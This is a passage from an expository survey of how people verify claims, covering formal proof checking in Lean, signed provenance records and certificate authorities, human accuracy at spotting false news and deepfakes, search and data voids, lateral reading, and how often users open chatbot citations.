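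**The statement.** Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and any *n* of at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the theorem. It is more dangerous to write conditions that no numbers satisfy, because the theorem is then trivially true and the kernel will accept a short proof that establishes nothing.

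Buzzard also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to settle an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the code proves a corollary instead. A reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have believed that the computer had checked the conjecture.

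A short formal statement can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the objects in the theorem, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because most errors would have made the theorem false. The proof is evidence because the attempt could have failed, but it would not expose an error that made the theorem easier to prove.

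The same problem took up most of the expert review of OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof. Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and OpenAI had a formal proof that the quantum version exists as a well-defined mathematical object. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians examined it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they explain that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI had offered a particular formal theorem as the test of its claim, and without reviewers who knew the physics, it would in effect have chosen the standard for judging its own work. The committee found that theorem a bit too weak to establish that the object was Yang–Mills theory, so they wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

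A valid formal proof does not guarantee that the written version is sound. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written one. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Cole (*Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, 2026) that errors in stating a problem are serious, but that he worries less about mismatches in the argument if the result still stands. Such mismatches matter more to a mathematician who hopes to reuse the written method.

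In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, accepted the disproof even though it was wrong. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that a missing check in the kernel made it possible to prove a contradiction, and therefore anything. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

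Lean users already had an equivalent of Wheeler's second compiler, an independent checker called nanoda that a different programmer had written in a different language. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works if people keep both programs up to date, since it took two separate faults to defeat it. Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on such software for decades, is less impressed. He writes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error the main kernel had missed. This may be partly because there were few errors to catch. Breitner reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people found very few serious bugs in Lean until 2026, when AI models became good at looking for them.

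Breitner responded with a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote both under his supervision, and in November mathematicians used con-leche to help check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean's official kernel checks the proof about con-leche. That proof also assumes that set theory is consistent. Relying on one checker to verify another resembles the epistemic circularity described earlier, but it is less troubling than Roxanne's fuel gauge because the two checkers can disagree about later proofs and so expose an error in one of them.

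Rechecking a very large proof can also require a machine that few people own. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. People without such a machine depend on reports that the proof passed. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results checked in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". The authority is unusually good, because anyone with a large enough computer could expose a false report. But relying on it does not help people understand why a theorem is true, and the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) treats that understanding as part of what its million-dollar prizes are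 for.

Companies are beginning to use the same method on ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). They are about the compiled code, which Thompson's auditor could not check by reading the source. But users need to know exactly what Claude proved. A typical result is that test programs built from a library for a certain type of chip, running one task at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A program with Thompson's hidden password would probably meet that guarantee, because letting an intruder log in need not cause a memory error.

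### Signed records and trust anchors

A digital signature lets people check where a file came from without trusting whoever delivered it. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. The check fails if even one pixel of a signed image has changed.

The main attempt to use signatures against deepfakes is C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a signed record of how it made or changed a picture. Viewing software accepts the record if the signer's certificate traces back to an authority on an approved list, which serves as the trust anchor. At the start of 2026 the coalition closed its provisional list to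 new entries in favour of a permanent list for products that pass its conformance programme. A California law passed in 2025 requires large online platforms to show users this kind of provenance data from January 2027.

A valid C2PA signature shows that a particular device or program signed the file, not that the scene was real. Someone can use a camera that signs its files to photograph a deepfake on a screen. Cameras can also have faults. In 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and withdrew its certificates after a photographer got a Z6III to sign a picture from a camera that did not support the standard. A missing signature means little for now, because most cameras do not add one and many websites remove it. Signatures are most useful to people who want to prove that their footage is genuine. A broadcaster that signs its footage makes it harder to forge, which restores some of the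 evidential value that Fallis thinks videos have lost.

Web browsers have relied on a similar arrangement for much longer. When someone visits their email provider, the browser relies on companies called *certificate authorities* to vouch that the public key it receives belongs to that provider and not to an eavesdropper. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into one of these companies, the Dutch firm DigiNotar, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one that covered Google's websites. Somebody then used the Google certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Most of the victims would have seen the usual sign of a secure connection.

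In July, DigiNotar discovered the break-in and kept quiet about it. The fraud became known in late August, when Google's Chrome browser showed an Iranian user a warning. Chrome had a short built-in list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates within days, including genuine ones that Dutch government websites depended on, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September.

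Checking the certificate more carefully would not have helped the people in Iran, because the certificate was valid. A second check that did not go through DigiNotar exposed the fraud. Browser makers later extended this idea by requiring certificate authorities to record new certificates in public logs, where website owners can look for certificates they never requested.

### Minimal-trust investigations

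A few people try to do without trust anchors as far as they can. In *Minimal-trust investigations*, Karnofsky (2021) describes looking into a question while taking as little as possible on anyone's word, and says this has shaped how he thinks more than any other activity. He also says that most of his beliefs rest on trusting others. For example, he brushes his teeth twice a day without having read a study on it, because most reasonable people seem to think it worthwhile.

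The reason is largely time. Douglas and colleagues reported on 3 November that the Yang–Mills committee was still comparing definitions, and the committee gave its verdict on the first submission later that month. Five leading experts spent weeks on a single claim, even with a computer checking the proof for them. The person with the two medicines could spend a few evenings reading the three papers closely, but to avoid having to trust the researchers, they would have to run another trial, which would take volunteers, a laboratory and many months.

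The overseer could compare all 40 citations with their claims in about a day. Reading every paper closely enough to test its arithmetic, at half a day each, would take four working weeks, and the overseer would still be relying on the researchers for the data. A faster approach is to pick one citation at random from each report and trace it as far back as possible. After 20 reports the overseer would have a small track record for the AI system, of the kind Goldman recommends, compiled without relying on the system's own account.

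## How accurately ordinary people judge claims and search for the truth

Few people have time to trace a citation to its source. Most decide whether a claim sounds right or a picture looks real, or they type a few words into a search engine. These are three different abilities, and a person can be good at one and bad at the others. Someone who rejects a made-up headline could still be fooled by a cloned voice on the phone, and might even come to believe the headline after searching for it.

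### Judging news without looking it up

Experiments on misinformation usually show people a mix of true headlines and headlines that professional fact-checkers have found false, and ask how accurate each one is. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, by Pfänder and Altay, combined 303 results from 67 articles that used this method, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. It measured *discernment*, the degree to which people rate true items as more accurate than false ones. On average, people rated true news 1.12 standard deviations higher than false news, a large difference. If the ratings of each followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of true news would be higher than one of false news about 79% of the time.

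On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated true headlines about 0.60 on average and false ones about 0.36. Perfect ratings would have been 1 and 0, so participants were off by 0.40 on true news and 0.36 on false news. They erred slightly more by doubting true news than by believing false news. This scepticism was clear only for headlines that went against a participant's politics. Political agreement had no detectable effect on how well participants told true headlines from false ones.

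Pfänder and Altay conclude that getting people to accept true news could improve their judgement more than getting them to reject false news. This matters for anyone tempted to respond to the regress argument by doubting everything. A person who rated every headline 0 would never believe a false one, but would have no discernment.

People would probably do worse against fabrications made to deceive careful readers. False news tends to be more sensational, partisan and surprising than true news, because its makers want attention, and Pfänder and Altay suggest that many readers notice this. People also tend to distrust the same outlets that fact-checkers rate poorly. But someone who invents a drug trial wants it to look dull and ordinary. Scott Reuben's articles had none of the usual signs of false news and appeared in journals that anaesthetists trusted.

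These experiments are also easier because of how their false headlines are chosen: fact-checkers can label only falsehoods that somebody has noticed. If researchers in 2007 had included Reuben's finding about celecoxib and pregabalin, they would have counted it as true and marked participants correct for believing it.

### Telling genuine items from fakes

People are much worse at judging whether a speaker is lying. Pfänder and Altay say that people do no better than chance at this, because most of the cues they rely on are unreliable. The best-known estimate, from a 2006 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, is slightly higher, at 54% correct. Participants believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies. Finding a speaker believable is therefore very weak evidence that the speaker is telling the truth, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.15.

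Research on deepfakes has given similar figures. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and estimated accuracy at 55.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The confidence interval ran from 48.9% to 62.1%, so the result does not rule out guessing. Average accuracy ranged from 52% for text to 62% for audio and was not clearly above chance for any type of fake.

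*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) covers only still pictures of faces. It found almost the same average accuracy, 56.1%, but concluded that people do better than chance. The disagreement hardly matters to someone deciding whether a profile picture is real, since people are wrong about 44% of the time either way. Participants were more accurate on real faces than on fake ones. Training helps a little. In experiments that tried to improve detection, for instance by giving feedback, average accuracy was 62% in Stockner and colleagues' analysis and 65% in Diel and colleagues'.

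Results for newer fakes vary widely. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people sorted real photographs from portraits made by two image generators available in July 2025, and they were right 85.2% of the time. Two thirds of the images in the pool were AI-generated, so if the trials matched the pool, someone who always answered "AI" would have scored about 67%. Even so, 85% is far better than the older averages.

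People who said they looked for odd textures or a painting-like appearance tended to do better, but developers can remove those flaws. Accuracy fell with age. Among people using phones, it dropped by 0.6 percentage points per year of age, or about 24 points between 25 and 65.

The result was different for video. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them AI-generated, and accuracy was 60% overall. It was 79% for clips in which an AI tool had animated a still picture, but only 43% for clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from a written description. Participants called 57% of the Veo 3 clips real, compared with 64% of the genuine clips. Genuine clips were therefore only about 1.1 times as likely to be called real (the likelihood ratio), so a viewer's impression that a clip was real was almost no evidence about whether Veo 3 had made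 it. The study used only six Veo 3 clips, and designers had picked the best of several attempts, as a forger would.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a 2025 Microsoft study in which people correctly identified AI-generated images 62% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook an AI voice clone for the real speaker in 80% of cases. A clone can sound like the right person without passing for a genuine recording, but a fraudster posing as a relative needs that resemblance.

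AI generators have improved since these studies, but people have had more practice at spotting their output. Kim and Kim therefore present their result as a snapshot of one period. The 85% for portraits would be a poor guide to how well people judge videos made today.

These experiments are also limited because participants only judge a fixed item. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) points out this limitation and studies a Reddit forum where users examine suspicious media together. Outside the laboratory, people can also consult other sources, for example by asking who first posted a picture and whether anyone else has a copy.

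### Searching for evidence about the news

Many guides to spotting misinformation advise people to look a story up. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested this advice in five experiments between late 2019 and late 2021, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023). In all five, searching made Americans more likely to believe false news.

Aslett and colleagues recruited participants through the survey company Qualtrics for the first four experiments and through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, for the fifth. On each day of the first experiment, they took the most popular article of the past 24 hours from each of five groups of outlets. Two groups were mainstream, one liberal and one conservative, and the other three were made up of low-quality sites. Participants rated the articles within 48 hours of publication,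 so that the news would still be fresh. Six professional fact-checkers also rated them, and the researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as correct.

Aslett and colleagues told the searchers to look for evidence about the article's central claim from another source, preferably one they trusted. The searchers then rated the claim as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. The first and fifth experiments compared searchers with a separate group who had no such instructions. In the others, the same people rated an article before and after searching. The table shows how much searching changed the share of "true" ratings, in percentage points.

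| Experiment | People who rated false articles | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | 1,748 | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people, before and after | 1,010 | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3. As 2, but three to five months after publication | 982 | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As 2, but only articles about COVID-19 | 386 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5. Separate groups, with Google results recorded | 1,072 | +10.7 | +15 |

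Searching made people more likely to rate false articles as true, and all the increases were statistically significant. In the first experiment, people who were not told to search rated false articles as true about 30% of the time, and searching raised this to about 36%. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false or misleading changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false or misleading.

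But searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, although the increases in the second and fourth experiments were small enough to be due to chance. In the two experiments with separate groups, belief in true articles rose more than belief in false ones, so searching may have made people slightly better at telling them apart. In the other three, belief in false articles rose more. Those three had no group that rated an article twice without searching, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the article again. The results are better evidence that searching makes people more likely to believe what they look up than that it makes them worse at telling true from false.

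Whether that readiness does harm depends on what people look up. If nine in ten of the articles were true, the first experiment's figures would give about 6.5 extra correct beliefs per 100 articles and 0.6 extra false ones. People probably search more often for stories they already suspect, which could make the balance much worse.

### What the searchers saw

In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the first ten Google results that searchers saw. Aslett and colleagues graded the sites using NewsGuard, whose journalists score news sites from 0 to 100, and counted any site scoring below 60 as unreliable. Of the people looking up a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of those looking up a true one.

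Searchers were more likely than the comparison group to believe false articles when at least a tenth of their results came from unreliable sites. When all ten results came from very reliable sites, searchers were about as likely as the comparison group to believe the false articles, so even good results did not seem to help people reject them. The comparison doesn't prove that unreliable results caused the false beliefs, because people who got such results tended to have lower digital literacy and may have differed in other ways too.

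Searchers were about 2.5 times as likely to see at least one unreliable site when the article they were checking was false, so anyone who could recognise one could have treated it as evidence against the article. Many searchers apparently took such sites as confirmation instead.

The wording of a search also affected its results. About 9% of searches consisted of the article's exact headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of the gap arose because searches returned the original article, but the figures were still 57% and 18% when that article was excluded. One false story warned of an "engineered famine" caused by COVID-19 policies. Searches that put "engineered" before "famine" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches that mentioned famine without "engineered" never did.

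### Data voids

Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, explain why this happens. A *data void* is a search term about which little relevant material exists, or only bad material. A search engine can rank only the pages it has, so anyone who writes about such a term can easily reach the first page of results. Searchers rarely look further. Fewer than 3% of searches on Microsoft's Bing led to someone opening the second page.

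Their example of a natural void is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas place name that hardly anyone searches for. Other voids open suddenly, as one did in November 2017 when a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, and many people began searching for the town's name. Within hours, activists had posted enough false claims linking the gunman to the left-wing movement Antifa to influence the first page of results. A third kind forms around a phrase that only one side uses. "Engineered famine" fits this pattern, since other outlets wrote about famine without calling it engineered.

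Inventing a term gives a forger an ideal data void. At first, a search for the made-up disease bixonimania could lead only to pages that Osmanovic Thunström's team had planted.

It is hard to know how common data voids are. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of 1.4 million searches that social media posts had urged people to make. Google sometimes displayed a banner warning that the results might not be reliable, but in October 2023 it did so for only about one in 5,000 of these searches. Using their own model, the researchers classified between 0.4% and 1.2% of the results pages as low-quality voids, or 29 to 58 times as many as had the banner. These searches are not typical, because people often share them to promote a particular view. The banners stopped appearing in August 2024, although the results had hardly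 improved.

Voids can fill as journalists and fact-checkers catch up. In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025), Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues had a language model search for the false articles from Aslett and colleagues' fifth experiment more than two years after publication. The results averaged about 95 on NewsGuard's scale, compared with 83 to 87 for the original searches. The later searches used Bing instead of Google, so the figures are not strictly comparable. In Aslett and colleagues' third experiment, searching still increased belief in false articles three to five months after publication, so a void may last long enough to mislead many people.

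### How far the search effect holds

Part of the search effect may come from articles whose truth was debatable. Aslett and colleagues' fact-checkers often disagreed with one another, and the effect was weaker for articles that most of them called false. When the researchers kept only articles whose label would stay the same if one fact-checker switched verdicts, the effect pointed the same way but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments they examined. Rating a debatable article as true was a less obvious mistake than believing a plainly invented one.

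In the fifth experiment, which found the largest effect, 62% of those assigned to search dropped out, compared with 20% of the comparison group. This was probably because the searchers' browser extension was awkward to use. Those who finished in the two groups were similar in age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could have differed in patience or in how easily they were persuaded.

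Elsweiler and colleagues reanalysed the searches from that experiment and argue that how people search matters more than whether they search. People who correctly identified a false article made an average of 1.8 searches, against 1.5 for the others, and used fewer of the headline's words in them. The researchers also ran a new study in which 200 Americans searched for evidence about new false articles. About 59% recognised that the article was false and 31% believed it. Everyone in this study searched, so it cannot show whether searching helped.

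They also tested four search tips. Of the participants advised to read all the search results before writing a query, 78% identified the false article, compared with 60% of those who received no tip. Participants given one of the other three tips, such as using their own words, did slightly worse than those given none. Each group had only about 40 people, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The tips also did not significantly improve the quality of the search results.

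Another experiment found that searching clearly improved accuracy. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, asked 321 Americans to check claims using whatever websites and tools they normally would. They judged 73.2% of claims correctly, compared with 59.1% for a group who read unrelated news. Ten days later, on claims new to both groups, those who had searched scored 77.1% and those who had read the news scored 61.4%.

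Churina and colleagues recruited the searchers after the other groups instead of assigning people at random, which weakens the comparison. Fewer than half of the searchers came back after ten days, and the more diligent ones may have been more likely to return. Some may also have asked a chatbot, since the instructions allowed any tool.

The choice of claims probably explains much of the difference from Aslett and colleagues' result. Churina and colleagues took theirs from fact-checking organisations, including Snopes, so someone who searched for one had a good chance of finding a professional's investigation of it. Aslett and colleagues' participants mostly searched within days of a claim's publication, when few such investigations could have been online. Searching seems to help when someone reliable has already answered the question and the searcher finds that answer.

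Even then, searching takes some persistence. Churina and colleagues also conducted a small set of interviews, in which many people gave up checking a claim within five minutes out of frustration or fatigue.

### Lateral reading

Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students mostly stayed on the page and were often misled by features such as an official-looking logo or web address. The fact-checkers glanced at the page, then opened new tabs to see what others said about the organisation behind it, a practice Wineburg and McGrew call *lateral reading*. They reached better conclusions than the other two groups in much less time.

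In one task, participants compared pages from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had split from it over adoption by gay couples. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable, but most students chose the College. The College's page looked professional and cited research, and it gave little sign of how few doctors the group represented.

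Few young people seem to read laterally without training. Joel Breakstone, Wineburg and colleagues tested 3,446 American high-school students who had a live internet connection. In one task, the students saw an anonymous Facebook video of supposed voter fraud in the United States. A short search would have revealed that the footage came from Russia, but more than half of the students called the video strong evidence of fraud, and only three traced it to its source.

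Teaching can help. Wineburg and colleagues later studied 499 high-school students in one school district. Those who had six 50-minute lessons on lateral reading improved more than those who had the usual classes. Churina and colleagues reviewed such studies and say that people who are taught lateral reading use it more often and judge more accurately. But they add that even trained learners still rely on weak signs of credibility, and that the effects of lessons in judging information fade without reinforcement.

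Aslett and colleagues' participants also left the page to look for other sources, yet they came to believe more false stories. They searched for evidence about the claim, while a lateral reader first checks who is making it. A search for "engineered famine" finds other people who use the phrase. A lateral reader would instead search for the website's name, and might find a description of its past mistakes. Wineburg and McGrew also noticed that fact-checkers read down the list of results before clicking on any, which is similar to Elsweiler and colleagues' most promising tip.

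### When the other pages are fabricated too

A lateral reader relies on other pages to judge whether a page is misleading, so premise 3 of the regress argument applies directly to this method. The trials of lateral reading took place on the ordinary web, where most pages about a well-known organisation are honest. They show that the method works when one page is misleading and the rest are not, but they did not test it in cases where a forger had written the rest too.

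A forger would find it hard to defeat the method in the case of the children's doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics has existed since 1930, and thousands of newspapers, hospitals and government reports mention it. To make the College look larger, a forger would have to alter many records that other people control. An organisation founded last month is much easier to fake, because a forger can also write its reviews, news coverage and staff profiles.

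Finding nothing about an organisation that claims to be long established is therefore useful evidence against it. A medical institute that says it has run trials for 20 years should have left traces in places it does not control, such as trial registries, court records and old newspapers. But small, honest organisations sometimes leave few traces too, and a reader who rejected every unfamiliar source would repeat the mistake of doubting true news.

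Someone who suspects planted pages can also avoid the search engine and start from a source they knew before the question arose. The person with the two medicines could type in the address of the national medicines regulator and look up each medicine's official leaflet, which lists known interactions. If they pasted the assistant's sentence into a search engine instead, they would be more likely to find pages that repeat it, including any the assistant had drawn on.

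This works because other people have studied common medicines for years. An overseer reading an AI-written report about a new result can look up the background in the same way, but a search for the result itself may find only the report and pages that repeat it.

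## Whether users, editors and courts check the citations they are given

A citation protects readers from a false claim only if somebody opens the source. Each reader can hope that the journal's editor, the client who paid for the report or the judge who received the filing has already opened it, but often nobody has.

### How often people open a source

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates ask nine chatbots questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn. They asked the students to judge whether each answer was accurate, but did not mention the references. The students used references most with ChatGPT, where they hovered over them about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Most satisfaction ratings were above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to give a reliable rate,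 but larger studies have also found low rates.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions with answers from an imaginary AI system. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance and made half of them wrong. When an answer came with three links, people opened at least one of them 22 to 28% of the time, depending on the type of answer. This rate was low mostly because 189 participants never opened a link. Another 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance.

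In a smaller study, the same researchers watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. The participants opened sources 64% of the time, perhaps because someone was watching. Higher stakes do not seem to make people open sources more often. According to *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people in an earlier experiment opened links only about 7% of the time, even though the questions were about health.

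Outside the laboratory, the rates are lower still. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. The summaries seem to cause much of that difference, since *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a randomised field experiment in which they reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Some of the difference may also arise because Google shows summaries mainly for questions that need less reading.

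People describe themselves as more careful than the click rates suggest. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time. Another 14 people said they always did, and 39 said they never did. Both findings can be true, since someone who opens one link a month does verify some of the time. The most common method people reported was looking for more information online, which a count of clicks on the chatbot's own links doesn't include. Many of the Google users probably wanted a quick fact that they had no reason to doubt.

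### Trust in citations that nobody opens

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether even irrelevant citations make people trust an answer. About 300 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. For some of those who saw citations, the researchers replaced the real web addresses with ones from other participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about cooking.

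People rated answers with citations higher than answers without, and five citations raised ratings no more than one did. Ding and colleagues say in their abstract that the increase held even for random citations, but their detailed results are more mixed. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. After looking at a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations.

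Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and people had to move the mouse over it to see the address. They did this for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. Anyone who didn't saw the same kind of number whether the citation was relevant or random. The lower ratings for random citations must therefore have come either from the few who looked, who may also have become suspicious of later answers, or from chance differences between the groups.

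People who checked also trusted the answers less, but this does not show that checking reduced their trust. Ding and colleagues expected people who already doubted an answer to be more likely to check it.

It can be reasonable to trust an answer more because it has a citation, even if you haven't opened it. If a system cites a page only when it has found one that supports its claim, false claims will receive fewer citations, so a citation is some evidence that the claim is true. But in this experiment, the chatbot wrote its answer first, and then the researchers' software searched Google for related pages. The citations were not evidence that an answer was true, because a false answer would have received one as easily as a true answer.

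Kim and colleagues found that when Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, but lowered their rate of agreement with Theta from 78% to 68%. Some people evidently found the right answer by reading the sources. Others took the links as a sign of quality, and 29 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when it gave no sources.

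### What people gain by checking

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a source spent about twice as long on the question and answered correctly 60% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had links but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to open sources, so more careful people may have been both more likely to open them and more likely to be right. But the difference was larger when Theta was wrong (37% against 24%) than when it was right (82% against 75%), as we would expect if reading the sources helped.

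Even so, people who opened a source got the answer wrong 63% of the time when Theta was wrong. The researchers had examined the sources and found them all real and relevant. But they had chosen questions that most people get wrong, and people who opened a source spent only about two minutes on the question. A reader can easily miss the one relevant number on a long web page in that time.

People could have caught some of the errors without opening any sources. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it listed, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, make the share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People agreed with 70% of these answers, either missing the contradiction or ignoring it, compared with 83% when the explanation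 was consistent.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that compared reading the evidence with reading an AI system's account of it. Eighty people, recruited online, each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be misleading. One group saw only the claim. A second group also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, a third saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages, and a fourth saw both. The fifth group saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim.

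| What people saw | Correct on all claims | Correct when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

The passages and the explanation helped about equally overall, but reading the explanation took one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. However, people who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. People who saw both sides, or the explanation with the passages, were less likely to follow a wrong explanation, but neither group was more accurate overall than people who had only the passages.

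ChatGPT's explanations were right 78% of the time, so someone who agreed with all of them would have scored 78%. People who used their own judgement scored 74%. They rejected about one in eight correct explanations and accepted about two in three wrong ones.

The model was GPT-3.5, and current models make far fewer mistakes. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 95% of the time, those who read its explanations would score about 84%, and those who read the passages about 78%. Someone who always agreed with the model would score 95%. Checking an accurate system is therefore worthwhile only for people who can catch its errors without rejecting many of its correct answers. But those few errors may matter a lot, as in the question about the two medicines. People who read the explanations would still accept most of these errors.

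### Putting the evidence beside the answer

People check much more when checking is easy. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to consider eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict and two documents the system had used. The documents were on the same screen and opened with a click. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Among people who also saw an AI-written explanation, 55 to 57% opened every document, compared with 83% of those who didn't.

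Participants accepted the AI system's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people agreed with 68 to 83% of wrong answers. It would be a mistake to put the whole difference down to where the evidence was, because the experiments differed in other ways too:

- Kim and colleagues' participants had to choose between Theta's answer and the opposite one. Warren and colleagues' participants could choose to "do more research", which is an easier way to reject a verdict.
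- Kim and colleagues linked to whole web pages, while Warren and colleagues supplied two selected documents, and their explanations referred to specific parts of them.
- Warren and colleagues gave everyone access to the documents. Without a comparison group that had none, the experiment can't show how many errors the documents prevented.

Warren and colleagues also told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable and hid where they came from. Their experiment therefore tested whether people compare an AI verdict with the evidence, not whether they notice that the evidence is false. Some participants tried to work out the source from the style and took statistics as a sign that it was respectable, though someone fabricating a source can easily include statistics.

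An overseer could use the same idea by having each cited passage appear beside the claim it is meant to support. The passage would have to come directly from the publisher's copy, because if the AI system typed it out, the overseer would be comparing one piece of the system's output with another.

In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built something similar for data analysis. Suppose a chatbot reports that 31.3% of an online shop's mobile visitors from South Africa abandoned their carts. A user who moves the mouse over this figure sees that the chatbot subtracted the 36% of those visitors who reached the checkout from the 67.3% who put something in their cart. Even a user who can't read code can check the subtraction and see which visitors the chatbot counted.

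Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 people each. In one, all the claims were correct, and people judged them more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In the other, some claims contained errors, and people judged the incorrect claims less accurate with the citations than with the underlying code or no explanation. This is encouraging, because a method that merely made claims look better supported would have made the incorrect ones more believable too. But readers cannot tell from the citations whether the shop recorded its visitors correctly.

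### Labels that say how far to trust an answer

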